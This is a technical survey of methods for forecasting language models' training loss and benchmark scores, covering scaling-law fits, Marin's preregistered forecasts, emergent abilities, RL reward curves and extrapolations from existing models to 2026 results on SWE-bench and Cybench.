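Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. This contradicted Kaplan and colleagues, who had concluded from their own fit in 2020 that model size should grow much faster than data. According to Lourie and colleagues, the earlier advice led developers to train a generation of language models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to technical choices, such as which parameters to count and how to tune models of different sizes.

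In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to replicate one of the Chinchilla paper's fits, found that the published constants matched the data poorly, and estimated new ones.

The choice of small runs can cause trouble too. After Chinchilla, many researchers trained all their small models with the same number of tokens per parameter. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that this makes the fit fragile. Suppose every run uses k tokens per parameter, so that D = kN, and suppose α and β are equal. The formula becomes

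L = c + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

and the small runs can determine only the sum in brackets. Many pairs of A and B give the same sum. The researchers then can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger models and how much from more text, even if the curve passes neatly through every point. This does little harm if the final run uses the same ratio, but it could badly mislead a developer who wants to use a different one.

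The remedy is to include some small runs with unusual ratios of tokens to parameters. Marin did this in Delphi, a set of models it trained to study scaling. At each of several compute budgets, it trained models of different sizes and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes a model with 6.7 billion parameters that trained on 7 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. The largest Delphi model trained on about 25 tokens per parameter. The 6.7-billion-parameter model is useful for the fit because it was probably much too big for its compute budget.

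It may be worth training a smaller model than the one with the lowest loss for a given training budget, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for each customer. The developer would train it on far more text than the formula recommends and accept a somewhat higher loss. Marin points out that such an "overtrained" model may be the better choice for heavy use. A planner can use the same formula to work out how much loss this would add.

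### Comparing recipes and finding faults

Developers also choose between recipes by fitting a curve for each and comparing how much compute each would need to reach the same loss. Hall reports that when Marin switched to a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the model's parameters process each token, the theoretical speed-up over the Delphi recipe was 6.7-fold. On the chips Marin was using, it was 3.6-fold. A planner needs both numbers because a design that requires less arithmetic may use the hardware less efficiently.

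Such comparisons can depend heavily on the estimate of irreducible loss. Lourie and colleagues compared putting normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range, before or after each main block of computation, a choice that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They fitted curves to models with 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. When they estimated a separate irreducible loss for each design, the curves predicted that putting the layers after each block would work better at sizes beyond any they had tested. When they assumed that both designs had the same irreducible loss, putting the layers before each block stayed ahead. They favoured putting the layers before each block, which is also the standard choice today, because it was easier to tune and scaled better over the range where they had data.

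Developers can also use the curve to look for bugs before a run finishes. *A Hitchhiker's Guide* found that researchers can generally estimate a model's final loss once training is about a third complete, so developers can stop a faulty run before spending the rest of its budget.

The 32-billion-parameter Marin model had faults of this kind near the end of training, when the team was lowering the learning rate and switching to better data. The Google Open Source Blog reports that a stored mathematics dataset had contaminated the training text, and that the method for shuffling the data had shifted the training loss. The team replaced the shuffling method, cleaned the data and repeated that stage, which went smoothly.

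Developers can't catch every problem by looking at the loss curve. Before Marin's largest run, Dial spent a month using the hardware as heavily as possible and checking plots by hand, hoping to find problems that nobody had thought of. One was a numerical error that made part of the network's output layer collapse, in about one run in ten and one step in 10,000. Developers can use a forecast to see that a run has gone off course, but they still have to find out why.

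### Forecasts that Marin registered in advance

Marin's forecasts are better evidence than OpenAI's in one important way, because the project has published them before training. The purpose of the forecasts is to plan training. Liang (2026) wrote in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, "we want to know it'll be good before we even start training."

| Model | Training tokens | Training compute | Result against the forecast |
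|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi model, 25 billion parameters | 628 billion | 1 × 10²³ | Within 0.2% |
| 129 billion parameters, 16 billion active | 1 trillion | 1 × 10²³ | Within 1% |
| Snowball, 67 billion parameters, 2 billion active | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | Within 1% |
| 535 billion parameters, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | About 2.5 × 10²⁴ | On course two weeks in |

("Active" parameters are the ones that process each token in a mixture-of-experts model. The compute figure for the largest model applies the 6ND approximation to its active parameters.)

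The Delphi result is the most accurate. Marin's *About Delphi* states that the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run it predicted. Lourie and colleagues didn't trust their curves much beyond a factor of ten, but their small models had at most 34 million parameters, while Delphi's small runs included models with billions. Delphi also extrapolated less far than OpenAI did, if OpenAI really extrapolated ten-thousandfold.

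Marin predicted a loss of 2.252 for the model with 129 billion parameters. An error of 1% would be only about 0.023, but by the arithmetic of the invented example, it might still correspond to a large difference in compute. According to Dial, neither this run nor Snowball had any sudden spikes in loss, a clear improvement on the previous year's 32-billion-parameter model.

The forecast for the 535-billion-parameter model is harder to evaluate. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) predicts the model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, based on runs 300 times smaller. The team called the prediction a lower bound on performance because it intended to keep improving the model during training. In early September, about two weeks after the launch, Hall wrote that the run was matching the predictions and going "almost boringly well". Training finished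 on 5 November.

During training, the team changed the data mix twice and increased the length of text the model could process at once from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. These changes may well have improved the model, but they make the forecast a weaker test of the method. A run could beat a lower bound because the original curve was right and the changes helped, or because the curve was too pessimistic. Checking the curve itself would require comparing predicted and actual loss before the first change.

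Dial explains that Marin had 768 advanced chips for this run from mid-July and needed a model by December, which left about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. Every week the team asked whether it would end up with a better model by starting immediately or by spending another week making the training more efficient. It also chose the model's design partly for predictability. It avoided designs that differed much from those of its earlier runs, unless they had a large advantage, because it would have had to give up the evidence from those runs.

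All of these results come from the developers themselves, and most come from a single project. Companies are also more likely to publicise forecasts that worked, although Marin registers its forecasts, which makes failures much harder to hide. Even so, there is strong evidence that small runs can predict the loss of a large one if the developer keeps to the recipe and tunes the small models properly. Hall says the team knows "almost exactly what model we'll be getting" before it starts a run, which is roughly true for the purpose of deciding how to use a few months of computing time.

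A loss forecast isn't enough for somebody worried about a particular danger, since a predicted loss of 2.252 doesn't show whether the model would be good at finding flaws in software. Even comparing two models by loss can mislead. Dial warns against comparing Snowball's loss directly with that of the 129-billion-parameter model, because Snowball trained on more code. In the Delphi models that used less than about 10²¹ operations, Marin found that scores on standard tests stayed close to chance while the probabilities behind the answers steadily improved. To forecast what a model will be able to do, a developer also needs to work out how loss relates to performance on actual tasks.

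## Predicting task scores from training experiments

Alongside its forecast of GPT-4's loss, OpenAI predicted how often the model would solve the short Python problems in a test called HumanEval. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI extrapolated these rates from models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using the formula

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^−k

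Here C is training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, E is the average over a group of problems, and α and k are positive fitted constants. The left-hand side has the same form as loss, but uses the probability of getting a whole program right.

Suppose that α is 1 and k is 0.1 (invented values). The pass rate then rises steadily with compute:

| Compute, as a share of the final run | αC^−k | Typical pass rate |
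|---|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | 2.51 | 8% |
| One thousandth | 2.00 | 14% |
| One hundredth | 1.58 | 20% |
| One tenth | 1.26 | 28% |
| The final run | 1.00 | 37% |

The formula calculates a "typical" pass rate by averaging logarithms, which gives extra weight to hard problems. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its ordinary average is 50%, but its typical rate is 30%.

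OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, based on its smaller models' performance, and made a forecast for each group. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI did not explain this or give error figures. It also noted that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow, so the forecasts apply to groups of problems.

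### Problems that small models never solve

OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the groups. The formula doesn't work with a pass rate of zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and one unsolved problem would make the average for its whole group minus infinity too. Very low rates are also hard to measure. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given a large number of attempts.

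This is reasonable for testing a forecasting method, but small models often lack the abilities that worry safety researchers. Suppose a developer gives each of its small models 1,000 attempts at breaking into a test network, and every attempt fails. The true success rate could be zero, or it could be one in 10,000 and about to rise steeply. In either case, the developer has no trend to extend.

Counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds can make a rare ability easier to detect. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues studied this kind of score in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), using a formula like OpenAI's. They tested Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from each of two mathematics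 tests.

With one attempt per problem, the fitted curve for school mathematics flattened out at a pass rate of roughly 14%, however much compute a model had. GPT-4 scored 92% on the same test, so 14% can't be a general limit, although OpenAI had included some of the test's practice problems in GPT-4's training data. With about 100 attempts per problem, the apparent limit disappeared and the curve became steeper.

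The researchers then used the Pythia models trained with less compute to predict the results of the one trained with the most. The forecasts became reliable only when the smaller models included one with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Even then, the forecasts for one attempt per problem missed the logarithm of the pass rate by about 10%. If the true pass rate were 10%, the forecast would be about 8% or 13%. OpenAI extrapolated across a compute ratio at least ten times larger, but it controlled the whole training recipe and chose problems with pass rates it could measure.

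Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also tried a formula that predicts the pass rate from the probability a model assigns to a correct written solution. The formula's constants barely changed even when they were fitted only to models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the forecasts were no more accurate overall, and a forecaster would still have to predict that probability for a model that doesn't exist yet.

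### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues documented what they called "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent in small models and then appeared suddenly in larger ones. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic is an example.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that researchers can create a jump in scores by giving credit only for perfect answers, such as by counting a sum as correct only if every digit is right. The effect is larger for longer tasks. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95% on tasks with ten independent steps, the share of tasks it completes rises from 11% to 60% (0.80¹⁰ = 0.11 and 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60).

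Small gains in per-step accuracy can help explain sudden jumps in task scores, but the jumps are still hard to forecast. If a developer expects 90% accuracy per step on a ten-step task and the model reaches 95%, the developer will predict a 35% success rate when the actual rate is 60%. The developer must also know what the steps are and be able to score each one separately. This is easy for an arithmetic problem but harder for an attack on a computer system, where several routes may work and the attacker can recover from mistakes.

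Researchers mainly disagree about whether some measurable quantity always improves gradually before a task score jumps. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that abilities become predictable only after a model's loss falls below a certain threshold, which would mean that scoring methods don't fully explain some jumps. By 2026, Lourie and colleagues had concluded from the literature that better scoring removes some but not all of the irregularity.

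### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice scores can be hard to predict, even though the answers are short and the model only has to pick one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that the score depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong answers, which scaling laws usually leave out.

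Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 2% to the right answer and 1% to the most likely wrong answer, so it chooses correctly. A larger model is better at predicting the form of answers to such questions, and assigns 6% to the right answer and 8% to the wrong one. Its loss on the right answer is much lower, at 2.81 instead of 3.91, but it gets the question wrong.

Researchers tested five families of models on twelve sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured the correlation between the models' results and their training compute, where 1 is a perfect match. In one set of difficult school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the result was the log-probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers compared the right answer's probability with those of the other options, and it fell further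 when they recorded only whether the model chose correctly.

The researchers also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probability the model gives each option. This didn't restore predictability, so a more gradual scoring rule isn't always enough. Rylan Schaeffer, who led this work, also led the 2023 reply about all-or-nothing scoring, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a defence of emergence. The researchers suggest that forecasters should also predict the probabilities of the wrong answers.

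### Trends that reverse

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, produced several. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when a good bet lost or a bad one won. OpenAI's smaller models got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict.

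Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction, which is worse than getting its size wrong. The same could happen with a dangerous ability. If larger models have so far been worse at some harmful task, a developer might not test the next model for it, and that model might be better at the task.

### Predicting the score from the predicted loss

Since loss is easier to forecast than task scores, many researchers predict loss first and then convert it into a score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used this method for Llama 3, its 2024 family of models. Meta fitted the relationship between training compute and the model's loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from this loss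 to the share of questions the model got right, and combined the two fits to forecast the final score.

A common formula for the S-shaped curve is

score = b + a/(1 + e^(s(L − L₀)))

where b is the score from guessing, a is the most that a model can gain above guessing, L is the predicted loss, L₀ is the loss at which the model has made half of that gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. Take four-option questions with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, L₀ = 1 and s = 5 (the last two are invented). At a loss of 2 the model scores 25.5%, barely better than guessing. At 1.6 it scores 29%, at 1 it scores 62.5%, and at 0.9 it scores 72%.

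The loss can therefore improve for a long time before the score moves much, which gives a forecaster some warning that the score is about to rise. But the conversion can magnify errors. Near the middle of this curve, predicting a loss that is 0.03 too high lowers the predicted score by almost 3 percentage points. The forecaster also has to estimate the curve itself, and results from small models that all score at chance give hardly any information about where it will turn upwards.

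The method suits multiple-choice tests because the developer can measure the probability of each option. For tasks such as writing a program, where many different answers are correct, it isn't obvious which probability to measure.

### Predicting the score directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues, who work mostly at Apple, argue that the intermediate step does more harm than good. They trained models in 130 experiments, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens of text, and tested them on twelve benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. For models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they found that a simple formula fitted well:

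−log(Q) = A/C^α

Q is the score, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula closely resembles OpenAI's for GPT-4, except that it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms for individual problems.

They fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The direct forecasts missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method. (The paper gives the direct law's average error as 2.0 points in another comparison.) The two-step curves often fitted the small runs very closely but still extrapolated badly, so a close fit to existing models is weak evidence that a forecast will be right.

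The error also varies widely between benchmarks. In the comparison with an average error of 2.0 points, the formula was off by only 0.5 points on a set of science questions but by 5.6 points on school mathematics. A company may need to extrapolate much further than 6.7 times, because its next model may use far more compute than its small experiments.

Like OpenAI, the researchers left out cases with too little signal, fitting the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. They found that each benchmark has a minimum amount of compute below which forecasts are unreliable. When they trained models on ordinary web text, without the added code and mathematics, scores on general questions still rose predictably, but the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics. A developer that changes its training data therefore can't assume that its earlier curve still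 applies.

### Forecasts from the beginning of a run

A developer can also start the large run and use its early results to predict the rest. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to make such forecasts. They argue that tasks improve in too many different ways for a single formula to fit, and that average loss loses useful information because two models can have the same average but be good at different kinds of text.

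The researchers trained the forecaster on records of 144 training runs, which used 24 sets of training text and models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For a new run, they gave it the scores from the first 20% of training and the model's probabilities on 256,000 pieces of text, and had it predict scores for the remaining 80%. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves. The curves had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers gave them the true future loss rather than a predicted one.

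An error of 2 points is less impressive when scores hardly vary. On MMLU, a broad exam, always predicting the average score from earlier runs gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped curves and 2.0 for the neural network. About 90% of the network's overall advantage over the curves came from using early scores and a more flexible method, and about 10% came from the detailed probabilities.

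Two other results may be useful for safety. The forecaster's 80% prediction ranges contained the true result 77.6% of the time, so it was only slightly overconfident. It also worked on 13 tasks it had not been trained on. However, all the tasks were multiple choice, and Hu and colleagues warn that tasks requiring a model to write its own answer may behave differently. They consider better choices between training runs to be the most important benefit. Given the first fifth of two runs, the forecaster picked the better one 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curves.

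*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that may be more useful for rare abilities. It measures how well a model predicts each next token of a worked solution written by an expert. A model that can't yet solve a problem alone would score zero on the test, but it may still predict the crucial steps when given the solution up to that point. Its predictions could therefore show that it was getting closer to solving the problem.

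The researchers built 80 such measures. One is how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses, with extra weight on rare tokens. They used early checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to predict its scores after about 18 times as much training. The predictions' typical error over ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when forecasting from loss and 5.5 from compute alone.

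Despite these averages, the new measures gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. On one set of easy science questions, their forecast was off by 4.9 points, while the forecast from loss was almost exact. The results also come from a single training run, so they don't establish that a developer could use these measures on a small model to forecast a large model's scores.

Patel and colleagues showed that the measures follow smooth curves over a roughly fourfold increase in compute for harder tests, including olympiad programming and graduate-level science, but they didn't show that they could predict the scores. To use the method for a dangerous ability, someone would also have to write out expert solutions, such as complete attacks on realistic systems, and keep them secure.

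### How often the forecasts fail

Papers that propose a forecasting method tend to concentrate on where it works. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked for failures in data from existing studies. They concluded that most tasks have no predictable scaling law, even when the training and test text stay the same, and report that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Scores sometimes rose and then fell, showed no trend, or jumped.

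The figure depends on the tasks, models and methods in those studies, so it isn't a general probability that a forecast will fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better measurement might overcome the difficulties, and the later results with direct laws and neural forecasters are some evidence that it can. But Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that a law that holds in one experiment may not hold in another. A developer therefore has to check its forecasts on its own models, and it can check the forecast for its largest model only after training that model.

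Test conditions can affect a score as much as the model does. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) used twelve versions of Meta's Llama 2 to fit a formula that predicts scores from both compute and the amount of text in the prompt. They gave the models up to 511 worked examples before each question and found that the first few often helped a great deal. A forecast for questions without examples could therefore underestimate how well a model will perform when a user supplies good ones. The formula could also be inaccurate for models it wasn't fitted to, and it underestimated one small Google model's score on common-sense reasoning by 26 points.

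Developers who only want to improve a model can avoid part of this problem. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when they have equal loss, even if they differ in size or design. Lourie and colleagues also found that, in their own small models, scores on several simple tests followed a single trend when plotted against loss. If this holds, a design that reaches any given loss with less compute also reaches the accompanying abilities with less compute, and the developer can choose it without knowing what those abilities are.

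Some evidence conflicts with this rule. Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in what they can do, and Lourie and colleagues stress that the rule fails when the training data changes. Where the rule holds, a planner can rely on abilities improving along with the loss. This helps a safety team far less, because the team needs to know which abilities will improve and when.

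### Predicting the results of reinforcement learning

All of these forecasts concern pretraining. During reinforcement learning, developers track reward rather than loss, and the reward is often the share of problems the model solves. Until recently, they had no method for forecasting reward comparable to scaling laws for loss. Dhillon, Brandfonbrener, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to develop one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of computing (one GPU-hour is an hour on a single chip).

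They found that the results follow an S-shaped curve. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the formula as

r = r₀ + (A − r₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

In this formula, r is the reward after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, r₀ is the reward at the start, and A is the ceiling that the reward approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how quickly the reward approaches the ceiling. On a graph with a logarithmic compute axis, the reward rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

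Separating the ceiling from the speed helps planners because the recipe that looks better early on may be worse in the end. For example, two invented recipes both have r₀ = 0.2 and B = 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 0.6 and reaches halfway after 10,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 0.7 and reaches halfway after 30,000.

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
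| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

A developer that compared the recipes after 10,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one for a long run. By fitting the curves, it could see that the slow recipe had a higher ceiling. Real design choices can involve this trade-off. According to the survey, letting the model write longer answers and using larger batches of problems both raise the ceiling but slow early progress.

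Dhillon and colleagues tested their forecasts on an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours and on a larger mixture-of-experts model trained for 50,000. Both extrapolated curves closely matched the results as training continued. Performance on a competition mathematics exam also rose steadily, which suggests the improvement wasn't confined to problems like those in training.

This is good evidence that a developer can predict the later part of a reinforcement-learning run from its earlier part. Predicting a large model's performance from small models is a different task. The larger model matched and then overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A developer that assumed the larger model would follow the curve fitted to the smaller one would have badly underestimated the result.

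Two models with the same pretraining loss could end up with very different abilities, depending on which tasks they were later trained on and for how long. A lower loss probably gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, but it doesn't indicate how much reinforcement learning the developer will do.

A reward curve is also not enough for forecasting safety risks, because it covers only the tasks the developer has chosen to train, such as fixing faults in software. Training on such tasks may make the model better at exploiting faults too, but the developer won't have a curve for that ability unless it tests for it separately during training. In a limited first step, Patel and colleagues extended their measures to this stage for one 7-billion-parameter model and could predict them over nearly twice the training compute.

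### Average scores and rare abilities

Someone planning a training run can use an average score over ordinary tasks, which is easier to forecast than a score on a single task. Gadre and colleagues found in 2024 that individual tasks could be hard to predict, but that combining results from dozens of benchmarks gave a clearer trend. A forecast that is too high for mathematics and too low for reading may still be about right on average. A developer choosing between two designs only needs to know which will score higher, and a forecast can get both scores wrong but still rank them correctly.

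A safety decision often depends on a single ability, so errors in forecasting other tasks can't offset an error in forecasting that one. The benchmarks in these experiments are also mostly exam questions, short programs and mathematics problems. Small models already have some success on these, so a forecaster can measure their progress and check the forecast with little work. For a serious cyberattack, the early scores may all be zero, and checking a forecast takes much more work.

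Errors of the same size can also have very different consequences. If a developer's forecast for a reading test is 2 percentage points too low, its customers may not notice. But if the developer forecasts that a model will never succeed at a certain kind of break-in, and the true success rate is 2%, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting in at least once.

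## Forecasts made from existing models

Developers have released hundreds of language models, and many of their scores on standard tests are public. A forecaster can extrapolate from patterns in these scores without training any models. This matters for safety because few governments or universities can afford the series of training runs that a company uses to fit its scaling laws. A forecaster can also study a single finished model and estimate how often it will misbehave once millions of people are using it. Forecasters might use either method to warn of danger without helping anyone train a better model, though some forecasts also help with training.

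### A common factor behind many scores

Forecasters can start by plotting released models' scores against their training compute. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* covers 36 models with 11 designs, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The overall score on a large collection of tasks was moderately predictable, but scores on individual tasks were much less so.

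Some developers get much more ability out of the same compute than others, which makes forecasting harder. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) dealt with this by relating compute to a measure of general ability, and that measure to the score. They collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A family is a set of models of different sizes that share a training recipe.

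Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of the scores that best capture the differences between models. One weighted average accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. They interpreted these three as general ability, reasoning and programming.

A simplified version of their method, with only one ability factor S, has three steps:

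1. Calculate S for each model from its public scores.
2. Within each family, fit a straight line S = p + q log C, where C is training compute. The constants p and q differ between families, because some recipes are more efficient.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve from S to the score on a harder task, score = 1/(1 + e^−(r + sS)), using the same constants r and s for every family.

This invented example uses base-10 logarithms, with r = −6 and s = 2. Family B is ten times as efficient as family A.

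| Model | Training compute | Ability factor S | Score on the hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A, small | 10²² | 1 | 2% |
| Family A, medium | 10²³ | 2 | 12% |
| Family B, small | 10²² | 2 | 12% |
| Family B, medium | 10²³ | 3 | 50% |
| Family A, large (not yet trained) | 10²⁴ | 3 | 50% (forecast) |

A forecaster with only family A's scores of 2% and 12% would have little idea where the curve was heading. Family B has already reached the ability that family A's next model should have, so family B's score helps fill in the curve.

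Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to 47 models with relatively little compute and predicting the results of 30 models with more. They included tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. With this many models, the apparent jumps in performance became steep but smooth curves, and the researchers could often forecast the rise from models that scored only slightly above chance. Forecasts from compute alone were much worse. The researchers also registered their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including the largest version of Llama 3.1. They report that the predictions were accurate.

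They also used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. This evidence is thinner because they held back only the top tenth of models on each of two tests, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one test and GPT-4 alone on the other.

GPT-4 also already existed, and the researchers entered its scores on ordinary tests into the formula. They couldn't have started from its compute because OpenAI has never published that figure. Forecasting a model that nobody has trained requires the second step of the method, which works only if the developer keeps to a training recipe whose efficiency is known from earlier models.

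Anyone who can test 10 to 20 public models can use this method. It can help developers decide what to do after pretraining. For example, Ruan and colleagues found that chain-of-thought reasoning brings larger gains as models become more capable, while taking the most common answer from several attempts scales less well. They also found that programming scores were especially important for predicting a model's success as an agent, which a company might take as a reason to train on more code. Developers can't use the method to decide how to set up pretraining, for which Ruan and colleagues say costly training experiments are unavoidable.

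### The best scores at a given amount of compute

A forecast of the average model can mislead if the danger comes from the best one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how high scores go at each level of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing test results and tested roughly 2,000 more models themselves. Most of these were further-trained versions of public models. As a result, many models had the same pretraining compute but very different scores.

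The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with that much compute exceed. They chose this over the highest score because a few odd results could distort the maximum. At 10²⁴ operations, less than half the compute of Marin's largest model, they estimated these limits:

| Test | Estimated 98th percentile |
|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
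| Varied difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 70% |
| Broad professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH Level 5) | 54% |
| Reasoning about long stories (MuSR) | 54% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42% |

They then checked whether the limits held over time by fitting the curve to models from one period and comparing it with models from the next. On four of the tests, the share of newer models below the limit was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Newer models kept exceeding the old limit in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following instructions.

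This may be partly because post-training matters more for these two tests. Models fresh from pretraining already scored close to the limit on the knowledge test, but well below it in mathematics and instruction following. A forecaster who knows only a model's pretraining compute is therefore more likely to underestimate its mathematical ability than its general knowledge.

The check is also less demanding than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues compared the two periods only over the range of compute that both covered, so they tested whether the limits held for later models, but not for larger ones. Using the same limit at every level of compute missed the intended share by only 3.6 points on average across the six tests, compared with 2.2 points for the S-shaped curve.

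The paper presents the method as a way to plan training. A developer chooses a target score, uses the curve to estimate the compute it is likely to need, and budgets for it. This would be most useful to a company that has never run scaling experiments. A regulator could also use the curve to estimate the highest score that models below a certain amount of compute are likely to reach.

### From release date to test score

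By 2025, most leading developers no longer disclosed their training compute, so Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) also tried forecasting from release dates in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They focused on frontier models, those that scored higher than all earlier models, because these are the most likely to bring new risks.

They compared six methods. Each starts from either compute or release date, and either predicts the test score directly or predicts a measure of general ability first. The two measures were the main ability factor from Ruan and colleagues and a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the comparisons between them.

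The most useful method was to predict an Elo rating from the release date, and then a test score from the rating. The forecaster draws a straight line through the frontier models' ratings over time and extends it to a future date. The forecaster then converts the predicted rating into a score using an S-shaped curve fitted to all models.

The researchers back-tested the six methods on 38 models and six tests. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earliest group, and predicted the frontier scores in the next. They then added that group to the data and predicted the one after it. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

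| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Main ability factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The ability factor did slightly better than Elo, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their forecasts because nearly every leading model had a rating, while many lacked the test scores needed to calculate the factor. The errors are averages over few models, and some of the predicted periods were only about two months long, so the back-tests provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year or more ahead.

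A release date stands in for everything that improves over time, including compute, data and training methods. It is convenient for outsiders, but it gives engineers almost no guidance on how to improve a model. A company might still use a forecast based on release dates to estimate how good its next model must be to compete.

### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, and Cybench, a set of computer-security exercises. A model's score depends partly on the software around it, which supplies tools and instructions. With simple tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems, but the best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. The researchers therefore made one forecast for simple tools and another for the best available ones.

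| Test | January 2026, simple tools | January 2026, best tools | Date of reaching 90% with best tools | 95% range for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |

They also forecast that models would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, around December 2026. The 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to help much in deciding when to have safeguards ready.

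The forecast for SWE-bench was probably a little too high. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The forecast for Cybench was probably too low. In the same autumn, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the exercises, though it had ten attempts at each, which makes the test easier. Going by these two results, the forecasts missed by about 6 and 10 percentage points respectively, roughly as expected from the back-tests. Scoring the forecasts for simple tools would require running newer models with the same tools and the same limits on each attempt.

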